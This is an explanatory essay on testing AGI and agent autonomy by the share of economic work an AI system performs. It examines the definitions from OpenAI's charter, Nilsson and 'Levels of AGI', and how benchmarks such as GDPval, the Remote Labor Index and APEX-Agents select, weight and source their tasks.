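# Testing AGI and agent autonomy by share of economic work

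## What the definitions of AGI ask a test to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Some compare the system with the human brain, some look for the ability to learn new things, and some count a system as AGI once it can do a large enough part of the work people do for a living. The work-based definition is convenient for measuring progress because governments already record which jobs exist, what they involve and what they pay. A task-share test takes this approach and reports what fraction of a defined body of work an AI system does to a stated standard.

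The term "artificial general intelligence" has been connected with work since its first use. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), traces the term to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of machines that would be usable in almost any phase of industry or war that otherwise calls for a human mind.

### OpenAI's charter

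The best-known work-based definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new. The charter contains no test, threshold or list of the work in question. *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, repeats the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but not the definition. The 2018 definition therefore still has these gaps, which have mattered more since September 2026, when claims that AGI had arrived were openly disputed.

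"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much human help is allowed, so a tester has to decide. One person may hand a model a brief and collect the finished report an hour later, while another splits the same job into forty steps and corrects the model after each. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) contains a usable rule. The rater splits a task into subtasks and asks of each whether AI could finish it to a professional standard acceptable to a supervisor, client or regulator, without a human doing or redoing the work. The subtask still counts for the AI if a person briefly checks the output, as a supervisor might with any employee, but not if a person must substantially revise it. The rule does not specify how many corrections turn a check into a revision.

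The phrase "outperform humans" leaves open which humans a system must beat, and at what. A system might beat a beginner and lose to a specialist, or match the specialist's quality in a tenth of the time. Taken literally, "outperform" also excludes a tie. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test that uses freelance projects, defines its automation rate as the percentage of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. An agent that tied with the professional on every project would have an automation rate of 100% without outperforming any of the professionals.

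The definitions also differ on price. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, says "high-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves out price. A system that wrote excellent contracts at ten times a lawyer's fee could therefore meet the charter's definition but not the survey's.

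Whether an AI system can do "most" work depends on the unit used to measure work. Suppose an office job consists of ten subtasks that fill a 40-hour week, and a system can do seven of them, which take 14 hours in total. The system does 70% of the job by count, which is "most" of it, but only 35% by time. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* weights by time. Weighting by pay would give another figure if better-paid people worked some of the hours, and counting whole jobs would give zero because the system cannot do all of this one. The 2017 survey avoided the problem by asking about all tasks rather than most, and it asked some respondents a logically similar question about all occupations.

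OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that the phrase could serve as a yardstick and that it concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. They object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price, though their value may show up indirectly in the sale of books and films or in the career of a good manager. They also note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and infer that the company did not mean the phrase to include physical labour. The closure is weak evidence for this, because a company can drop a line of research without changing its goal. Physical work such as roofing also has economic value.

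Their other objection, which has had more influence on test design, is that economic value appears only when somebody uses a system, and law, ethics or custom can keep a capable system out of a job for years. Morris and colleagues therefore want definitions to rest on whether a system could substitute for labour, whether or not employers have let it. They also examine a rival economic test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. They consider this test narrower than the charter's definition and warn that a target of profit alone may lead to unwanted behaviour.

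### Nilsson's employment test

Thirteen years before the charter, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in *AI Magazine* that human-level AI would imply that machines could take over most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with the employment test. It would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) cites his article as an example of a pragmatic goal that AGI researchers could agree on.

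Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), show 22 of the more than 1,500 jobs listed in America's Job Bank. They include computer programmers, paralegals, geographers and marriage counsellors, as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers, farm workers and home health aides. At least eight of the 22 are manual jobs, so a system that works only through a computer could not come near a full score. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things.

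"Acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform". Nilsson also relaxed his own requirement. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he first required programs to perform the jobs, then settled for a demonstrated capability to automate them, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. Morris and colleagues make the same shift from deployment to potential. Employment statistics cannot reveal an unused capability, so somebody has to stage the work and judge the result. MIRI proposed a fixed list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. The post concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of occupations.

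A long list of jobs guards against a mistake that AI researchers had made before. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual endeavour, but the machines that later beat the best players could do little else. Nilsson argued for building general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. Fifteen hundred separate programs, one per job, would score 100% without being what he wanted, and the score would not distinguish them from a single system that had learned every job.

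*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a different criticism, that Nilsson's test covers only paid and recognised jobs and leaves out unpaid, inconspicuous contributions. The criticism applies equally to the charter if "economically valuable" means work that somebody pays for. Someone who cares for a parent at home does much of what a home health aide does, but only the aide's hours would count.

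### The tiers of "Levels of AGI"

OpenAI and Nilsson each define a single threshold, but Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels, modeled on those engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it with fluent, literate people.

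| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the original version) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scheme classes systems as either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. To reach a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most of these tasks, though it may do better on some. Physical skill adds to generality, but AGI does not require it, so a test of AGI need not include the dishwashers and roofers' helpers in Nilsson's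 sample.

Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter with level 4, Exceptional. OpenAI's wording also allows a reading just above the threshold of level 2, if "outperform humans" means "do better than the typical worker." Percentiles are hard to measure, because a tester needs many people's work on the same task, not just one professional's attempt, to know where the 90th or the 99th lies.

OpenAI's definition of AGI includes autonomy. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work.

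| Autonomy level | Division of work | General AI that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | None |
| 1, Tool | The human controls the task and hands over mundane parts | None; competent narrow AI is enough |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a human calls on it | Emerging |
| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Competent |
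| 4, Expert | The AI leads; the human guides, gives feedback or does sub-tasks | Expert |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or superhuman |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may have good reasons to keep a very capable system at autonomy level 1 or 2, such as safety or teaching. Someone learning to drive, for example, needs a car without self-driving. How much freedom people give an AI system at work is therefore weak evidence of how much it could handle.

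Morris and colleagues did not build a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google paper that starts from their levels, uses a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Testing on work instead is more realistic, because people already value the tasks, but the test then has to represent a whole economy.

### From a definition to a test

Testers divide that economy using terms from labour economics. An occupation is a kind of job, such as paralegal, and a task is one part of that job, such as drafting a contract. *The Future of Employment*, a study of computerisation, uses the same division when it describes routine occupations as those made up mainly of tasks with well-defined procedures. The standard inventory is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Nilsson seems to have already used a source connected to O*NET,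 since the web address on his slide for the Job Bank list includes "O*NET job code". A deliverable is the finished product of a task, such as a report, a spreadsheet, a 3D model or a video.

A language model alone produces text and cannot open a spreadsheet or save a file. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and a loop in which to act. A tester always measures the model and the scaffold together.

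Four kinds of instrument put these pieces to use:

- An expert-graded task set, such as OpenAI's GDPval, takes sample tasks from chosen occupations and asks professionals to compare the AI's deliverable with a human's.
- A freelance-project index, such as the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents projects that freelancers have done for pay and counts how many the agents complete at least as well.
- A usage-based index draws on records of what people ask an AI system to do, and estimates from them which work tasks people hand over.
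- A laboratory's index of its own work estimates how much of the research and engineering inside an AI company its models carry out.

Whoever builds one of these must make six choices, and the definitions settle very few of them.

1. The work counted. Every share has a denominator, the body of work of which it is a share. If a tester removes manual jobs from Nilsson's list, a system that works only on a computer earns a higher score without having improved.

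2. The tasks drawn. Nobody can run a system through all the work in the denominator, so the tester takes a sample. Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list everything a general intelligence could do, and they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks.

3. The grader. Professionals in the field, paying clients and a second AI model can all judge a deliverable, and each may accept work that another would send back.

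4. The agent's setup. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that drew out its best work. The human side has a setup too. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

5. The cost comparison. A tester may ignore time and money, or compare the price of running the model with a professional's pay. The comparison can also include the hours a person spends briefing the model and checking its output.

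6. The decision rule. Something must turn a score into a verdict, and *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the habit of declaring an occupation replaced once its automatable tasks pass a "somewhat arbitrary" threshold. Morris and colleagues decline to fix a number. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and mention 90% as an example of what a rule might look like. "Most", in OpenAI's charter, could mean anything above half. A system that outperformed people on three-quarters of the work counted would pass on the plain reading of the charter and fail a 90% rule.

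## Which work is counted

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest test to analyze because its designers published their rules for choosing the work. They started with the whole US economy and narrowed it in stages to 44 occupations, whose members then wrote the test tasks.

### How GDPval arrived at 44 occupations

They first kept the sectors that contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, from real estate at 13.8% down to information at 5.4%, and together they account for about 76% of GDP. Construction and education were among the sectors below the cutoff.

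GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. This puts some occupations in odd places. General and operations managers work in almost every kind of business, but GDPval lists them under retail trade.

Then they removed the occupations that were not mainly digital. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task as primarily manual or physical, or as primarily digital or knowledge work. Some tasks matter more in a job than others, so they weighted them using ratings from O*NET's surveys: how often workers do the task (out of 7), how important it is (out of 5) and how relevant it is to the occupation (out of 100). They divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three to get a score for the task. The digital share of an occupation is then:

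digital share = (scores of the tasks labelled digital, added up) ÷ (scores of all its tasks, added up)

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) keeps an occupation if at least 60% of its work is digital, and calls that threshold "a starting point".

Counter and rental clerks only just passed the 60% threshold for inclusion in GDPval. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled ten as digital, for a share of 63.9%. Each of those ten has a weight of more than 5.6%, so labelling any one of them physical would have excluded the occupation. Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-4o counted advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical, though both are conversations at a counter. "Digital" in GDPval therefore means something closer to "not manual" than to "done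 on a computer".

O*NET also had no ratings for 32 occupations, including software developers and project management specialists, so Patwardhan and colleagues counted tasks for those instead. To check the whole method, they compared their digital shares with a framework by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor that scores occupations on cognitive and manual content. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This is reassuring about the average occupation but gives little evidence about borderline ones like the clerks.

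Finally, they ranked the remaining occupations in each sector by total wages, meaning the number of jobs times average pay, and took the top five. Retail trade supplied only four, so the total is 44 instead of 45. Together these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say their budget limited them to nine sectors and five occupations in each. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, are in the test because real estate has few large digital occupations. Marketing managers, who earned about $66 billion a year as of May 2024, are not, presumably because their sector has five larger occupations. The government list includes recreation workers but not schoolteachers, although teaching is among the largest public-sector occupations, probably because employment statistics count schools under education.

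### How much paid work a perfect score covers

The $3 trillion compares with total US wages of $10.47 trillion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), the source of GDPval's wage data, gives 154,187,380 jobs at an average of $67,920 a year, and the total is the product of the two.

| Work counted | Wages per year | Share of the US wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary jobs in the table | $10.47 trillion | 100% |
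| GDPval's 44 occupations | $2.99 trillion | 29% |
| Their digital part, using GPT-4o's labels | $2.76 trillion | 26% |
| Their digital part, if each were only 60% digital | $1.80 trillion | 17% |

The lower two rows leave out the physical tasks in these occupations, as GDPval does. An occupation could qualify with as little as 60% digital work, and if all 44 were at that minimum, their digital work would account for only 17% of US wages. Most are well above the minimum. Weighted by wages, the digital shares that Patwardhan and colleagues list average about 92%, which gives the 26%. Both figures assume that pay divides among tasks in proportion to O*NET's ratings, and nobody has measured whether it does.

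The 26% also depends on GPT-4o's generous classification of work as digital. It rated registered nurses' work as 81% digital, and nurses have the second-highest total earnings of the 44 occupations, after general and operations managers. If the right figure were 40%, the share of the wage bill would fall to about 25%. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, which lowers the true coverage by an amount no one has estimated.

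The Bureau's survey omits the self-employed, most of agriculture, private households and the armed forces, and it does not count overtime pay. Including them would change both the numerator and the denominator, since many lawyers and estate agents work for themselves, but it could hardly raise the share from 29% to half.

A system that beat the professionals on every GDPval task would therefore have been tested on occupations that earn less than a third of US wages. To claim that it meets the charter's "most", somebody would have to argue that a system able to do the work of lawyers and financial analysts could also do the work of marketing managers. This is plausible for similar desk jobs, and there is a little evidence that results carry over. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares scores on synthetic benchmarks for individual occupations with GDPval's scores for the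 same occupations. The rank correlation averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean that both tests put the occupations in the same order. That is high enough to guess which occupations are harder for a model, but too low to replace testing them.

Adding occupations is the more direct remedy. For *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, the data company Snorkel AI created 83 tasks in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The combined set covers 80 occupations. The added tasks are also longer, taking experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's. However, they are not a GDP-weighted sample, and the study's reported results are still based on GDPval's own tasks.

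Coverage is also thin inside the 44 occupations. Published scores use the gold subset of 220 public tasks, five per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues matched these to O*NET and found that they touch 208 of 1,470 occupational tasks (14%) and 26 of 41 work activities (63%). The 1,470 must be the tasks of the 44 occupations, since O*NET lists many thousands in total.

The two percentages differ so much because work activities are broad categories, such as "thinking creatively", and one test task can count toward several. The 14% better reflects how much of the work a model has attempted. It slightly understates GDPval's coverage of the work it is meant to test, because some of the 1,470 tasks are physical and GDPval deliberately excludes those. But even if 40% of the 1,470 were physical, the 208 would be only 24% of the rest.

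GDPval's experts wrote tasks from their own experience, so a score on the 14% they chose may not match the score on the other 86%. Opinion polls can give good estimates from far smaller fractions of a population because they choose people at random.

### How much each piece of work weighs

After choosing the work, a tester has to decide how much each part counts. GDPval's headline score gives every task the same weight. The example task in a summary of *GDPval* for the ICLR conference is to write a PDF guide to booking members' accommodation, as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. Doing this task well adds as much to a model's score as doing a general manager's task well, although general managers as a group earn 265 times as much as concierges.

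Weighting by wages would correct this, but general and operations managers would then make up 16% of the score, registered nurses 11% and software developers 8%. These three occupations have only 15 tasks in the gold subset, which would determine about 35% of the score, so a few unusual tasks could move it by several points. Equal weights represent the economy less accurately but give a more statistically stable score.

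The share of economic work can be measured by hours worked, wages or value added. Value added is what a business earns from its sales minus what it paid other businesses for materials and services, and GDP is its total across the economy. The table below shows an invented economy with four occupations, each tested on five tasks. An AI system passes all the analysts' and clerks' tasks, one of the letting agents' and none of the care aides'.

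| Occupation | Tasks passed | Hours | Pay per hour | Wages | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 5 of 5 | 20 | $60 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Clerks | 5 of 5 | 20 | $25 | $500 | $600 |
| Care aides | 0 of 5 | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Letting agents | 1 of 5 | 10 | $30 | $300 | $2,800 |
| Total | 11 of 20 | 100 | | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| **AI's share** | **55%** | **42%** | | **59%** | **44%** |

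The same system does "most" of the work measured by number of tasks or by wages, but less than half measured by hours or by value added. Its share of hours is low because half of all working time goes on care. Its share of value added is low because the rent on the expensive buildings that letting agents handle counts as their sector's output, even though the agents receive little of it.

In GDPval, a sector's share of value added can differ widely from its share of wages. Real estate produces 18% of the value added of the nine sectors, but its five occupations earn only 2% of the wages of the 44 occupations. Professional and technical services produce 11% of the value added and earn 25% of the wages. Each of the two sectors has 25 of the 220 tasks.

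Wages seem the closest match to "economically valuable work", because they are what employers pay for the work itself, while value added also includes the return on buildings and machines. But wages depend on scarcity, bargaining power and licensing rules as well as the value of the work, so a wage-weighted test counts an hour of a lawyer's time as much as several hours of a care aide's. Hours are the natural measure of how much of people's working lives a system could take over.

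A tester could also weight each task by its own price. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's dollar value by multiplying its completion time by the occupation's median hourly wage. In the gold subset, the values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, with a mean of $398 and a median of $175. Based on the published quartiles, the most expensive quarter of the tasks holds at least 59% of the total value. Models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks grew longer, so weighting by price would probably have lowered their original scores.

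Weights matter much less for ranking models than for deciding whether one has passed a threshold. *ORQA* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of professional knowledge, scored fifteen models with occupations weighted by employment, by average wage and by the product of the two, and the models ranked in the same order each time. If one model is better than another at nearly everything, changing the weights will rarely reverse their order, but it can still move a single model across the 50% line, as in the invented economy.

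### Leaving out physical work

GDPval excludes manual work, and the Remote Labor Index effectively does too, because it uses freelance projects that people deliver over the internet. OpenAI says it focuses on knowledge work because that is where AI could raise productivity most.

There are practical reasons to leave physical work out. A language model has no body, so it would fail every roofing task, and testers would learn nothing new. Counting those failures would also make progress harder to see. If physical work were 40% of the total, a model that improved from doing a quarter of desk work to doing half of it would go from 15% to 30% on the combined scale, and the score wouldn't show that 60% was the most it could reach. Desk work also produces files, which a grader can compare without knowing who made them, while comparing roofs would require building them. The levels of AGI that Morris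 and colleagues propose, described above, do not require physical skill either.

One argument for counting work done by hand is that the charter makes no exception for it. Another is that it is a large part of the economy. In May 2024 the three largest US occupations were home health and personal care aides, with 4.0 million jobs, and retail salespersons and fast food and counter workers, with 3.8 million each. None of them is among the 44. Production occupations, mostly factory jobs, employed 8.7 million people, who earned about 4% of all wages. Cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds employed another 4.5 million.

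A more important reason to count physical work is that people who read a headline about "economically valuable work" are likely to think of all jobs. If physical work made up 40% of the wage bill and desk work the rest, a system that did 80% of desk work and no physical work would do 48% of all work. It would meet the charter's standard of "most" work only if physical work were left out. It would have to do more than 83% of desk work to pass half of the total.

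Both figures are useful, and a tester could publish both if the size of the excluded part were known, but for GDPval it is not. The missing 71% of wages includes physical work as well as desk jobs that the sector threshold and the five-occupation limit removed. Patwardhan and colleagues list digital shares only for the 44 occupations they kept. They also computed shares for the rest of the economy, and publishing those would show how much US pay goes to mainly digital occupations.

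Leaving out physical work also makes the result depend on where the line between physical and digital work is drawn. A nurse switches between bedside care and screen work many times in a shift, but the 60% rule either includes or excludes the whole occupation. A test that kept all occupations and counted only the digital tasks in each would avoid the 60% cutoff, though it would still depend on someone's judgment of which tasks are digital.

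### When automation changes what work is worth

Wages and GDP shares describe the economy of a particular year. If AI does a kind of work very cheaply, the price of that work falls, and it becomes a smaller share of total spending. Whether a system does "most economically valuable work" can then depend on whether the prices used are from before or after the automation.

Suppose an economy spends $60 on paperwork and $40 on care, and an AI system learns to do all the paperwork at a tenth of the price. At the old prices, the system does 60% of the work by value. If people buy the same amounts as before, they now spend $6 on paperwork and $40 on care, so the system's share at the new prices is 13%, even though it does the same work.

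The fall is not inevitable, because people may order more paperwork when it is cheaper. If they ordered twenty times as much, they would spend $120 on it, or 75% of the total. At a tenth of the price, they would have to order more than ten times as much for spending on paperwork to rise.

Economists have described the first of these outcomes since the 1960s, when William Baumol pointed out that some kinds of work hardly become more productive over time. A string quartet needs as many players for as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factories make far more goods per worker. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and a growing share of spending can go to work that is hard to speed up, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. If the charter's test uses current prices, it keeps giving more weight to the work that AI does badly. A system might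 automate one occupation after another and never reach half, because each occupation would make up a smaller share of the economy once it was automated.

Fixing the prices in a base year avoids this, but as time passes the test increasingly measures an economy that no longer exists, including jobs that have since disappeared. The charter doesn't specify a base year, but GDPval has one by default, since its GDP shares come from the second quarter of 2024 and its wages from May 2024.

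Wage weights have changed only slightly in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports a wage bill of $10.85 trillion for May 2025, 3.6% higher than a year earlier. Total pay for general and operations managers fell from $477 billion to $473 billion, or from 4.6% of all wages to 4.4%, while total pay for project management specialists rose from $109 billion to $118 billion. These changes may have nothing to do with AI, since jobs and pay shift every year for many reasons. Changes this small would barely affect a wage-weighted score, but a decade of them, or a year of rapid automation, could matter.

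The list of occupations changes over time, as does their pay. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues assembled the tasks of "buyers and purchasing agents" from three narrower occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* matched GDPval to a later edition of O*NET and dropped that occupation because the edition did not contain it. New work is harder to handle, because a task list drawn up before AI systems could draft reports has no entry for the paid work of checking those reports.

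## Where the test tasks come from

After deciding which work counts, a tester needs assignments, each with its files and a standard for a good result. Some testers buy projects already completed for clients. Others hire professionals to write new assignments like the ones they do at work, and a few then rework these until current AI systems fail them. The resulting sets differ greatly in difficulty. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) put the best score in February 2026 at 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents (tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers) and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

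### Buying finished projects

Before it built GDPval, OpenAI made a test from real freelance software jobs. SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, contains more than 1,400 jobs that the expenses company Expensify had offered on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The jobs paid $1 million in total, and individual jobs ranged from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In some of them the model writes the code, and in the rest it acts as the manager and chooses between proposals that freelancers submitted. Because each job has a real price, a tester can report how many dollars a model would have earned as well as how many jobs it completed. However, all the jobs come from one company's software.

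The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to many kinds of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI posted a job on Upwork in each of more than forty categories and asked the freelancers they hired for samples of past work. They recruited 358 people, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform, and collected 550 projects. After cleaning these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's own deliverable. Together the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work and about $144,000 in fees.

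One brief asks for five short animated clips to advertise a new pair of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The agent receives three pictures of the earbuds from different sides, one of the charging case, and one showing how the battery comes out. Brand and Burnham write that the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the work.

The prices are less reliable than SWE-Lancer's because freelancers reported their own fees, and some instead estimated a fair price for redoing the work. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but a few large ones raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. *Remote Labor Index* counts 207 projects that came through Upwork job posts, 7 from categories that Upwork lacks and 33 whose creators the team found online. The total of 247 is seven more than the final set, probably because a last round of cleaning removed some.

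Brand and Burnham think the index has an advantage in realism because its projects are real, but how well they represent freelance work in general is less clear. The team paid an average of $41 per sample, so freelancers had little reason to look for a typical project instead of sending whatever was at hand. Freelancers also had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work, which may have kept out projects that clients own. The team compared project length with 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found that the average times matched, but this comparison doesn't show whether the mix of projects is typical.

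Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, also start from finished work. Their set, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, leads, covers 55 fields of digital work. Each task goes through five stages:

1. An advisory committee recruits experts in each field.
2. An expert uploads a past project that took days or weeks, with its input files, the software and the expected result.
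3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as reviewers of conference papers do.
4. Engineers turn it into a program that sets up the task and scores the result.
5. A committee of experts checks the reference answer and the scoring limits.

The set has 1,490 "task instances", but some repeat the same procedure with different data, including 18 for one machining procedure. Sun and colleagues commissioned 530 of the instances instead of receiving them from outside, and 323 had not yet had their final checks when the paper appeared.

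### Having professionals write the tasks

GDPval's tasks are new assignments that professionals modelled on their own work. OpenAI required these professionals to have at least four years of experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten wrote tasks for the full set of 1,320. For each task, the writer supplied a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable.

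An OpenAI model then flagged possible faults, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work, and the author decided what to do about them. At least three people reviewed each task, with an average of five. The first checked it against the project's rules. The second, from the same occupation, judged whether a colleague could do it with the files provided. The third worked with the author until the task was good enough.

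In one task the agent plays a supervisor at a private investigation firm who has to write up an insurance claim. It receives reports by two field investigators and some AI-generated images, and must produce a single PDF report.

Experts rated the tasks in the gold subset 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation. This is good evidence that the tasks are realistic, but an expert who rates one task at a time cannot notice which kinds of work the set leaves out.

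For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), experts carried out whole projects before they wrote any tasks. Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert workers, put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams and gave them roles such as partner or associate. Each team worked on an invented project for five to ten days while one member played the customer. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became a "world", which had 166 files on average. The experts built 33 worlds and wrote 480 tasks in them, 160 for each profession.

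One of the banking tasks asks for a company's price-earnings ratio (share price divided by profit per share) to two decimal places. The agent has to find the price in the team's valuation model and the profit in a financial statement with a particular date.

Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch. Vidgen and colleagues found minor faults in the prompt, grading criteria or other data of about 10% of these tasks, and applied the fixes to the whole set. The experts had estimated 1.70 hours per task on average and took 1.37, so the estimates were about a quarter too high. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also rely on times that professionals reported for their own work, and an error of this size in those times would affect any comparison of speed or cost.

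### What the filters remove

Some work cannot easily become a test task, and every set leaves some out.

| Requirement | Set | Work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation with clients or colleagues | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Tutoring, coaching, customer support, project management |
| No private data | GDPval, Remote Labor Index | Most freelance legal work |
| No proprietary software | GDPval | Work inside an employer's own systems, such as a hospital's patient records |
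| No extensive tacit knowledge | GDPval | Work that depends on unwritten experience, such as knowing which supplier delivers late |
| Output that opens in a web viewer | Remote Labor Index | Desktop applications and files the viewer cannot show |
| A result that graders can judge at once | Remote Labor Index | Search-engine optimisation, whose effects take time to appear |
| An answer that a program can check | Agents' Last Exam, AutomationBench | Open-ended design |

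These requirements affect which kinds of work are tested, as well as how much. Graders of the Remote Labor Index have to look at or listen to the output, and Brand and Burnham think this is why the set leans towards multimedia work such as video and product design. Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" as a task because nothing in it can be checked objectively, but accept reproducing an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. An agent that scores well on such tasks has shown that it can reach a known target, but a game designer also has to decide what game to make.

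Most of the filters remove work that is hard to do from a written brief, which takes up much of professionals' time. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent 47% of their time on the core activities of the job. The rest went on meetings (14%), communication (14%), administration (11%), learning (9%) and unproductive time (5%). APEX-Agents draws its tasks from the core activities, so even a perfectly representative set of tasks would cover less than half of these professionals' working hours.

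### Instructions that leave nothing out

An agent in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or APEX-Agents gets one prompt and cannot ask questions, so the prompt has to contain or point to everything the agent needs. An employee often gets a vague request and has to find out what the manager wants, which file is current and how long the report should be.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by rewriting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower than with the full prompts, mainly because the model had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its results are not comparable with GDPval's main scores.

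The experiment probably overstates the model's disadvantage, because graders compared its work with that of a professional who knew the full context. Another professional given only the short prompt would also have guessed wrong or asked for more information. Still, the experiment shows that part of GPT-5's performance on GDPval depends on someone having already specified the task.

The experts who graded GDPval rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. This seems to conflict with the paper's acknowledgment that working out the context of a real task often takes effort. The graders may have compared the prompts with a good brief rather than an average request. Nobody has measured how much professional work comes with instructions this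 complete, so the score can't be corrected for the difference.

This problem is smaller in freelance work, where the worker starts with little context anyway. Still, the Remote Labor Index kept only projects with complete briefs and asked freelancers for clarifications and missing materials. An agent may therefore start with answers that the freelancer had to get from the client.

The worlds in APEX-Agents contain duplicate files and unfinished projects that have nothing to do with the task, so the agent has to work out what is relevant. Brand and Burnham think this probably makes the benchmark a better test of whether an AI system can "drop into" an unfamiliar setting, although they cannot say how realistic the deliberate mess is.

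### Tasks that depend on the web

Tasks that rely on the web can also break, because websites change after a task is written. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research and rely on live websites. They tested every link in the public tasks and found broken links in two of them. More tasks may be damaged, since a page can still load after its owner has removed the information the task needs.

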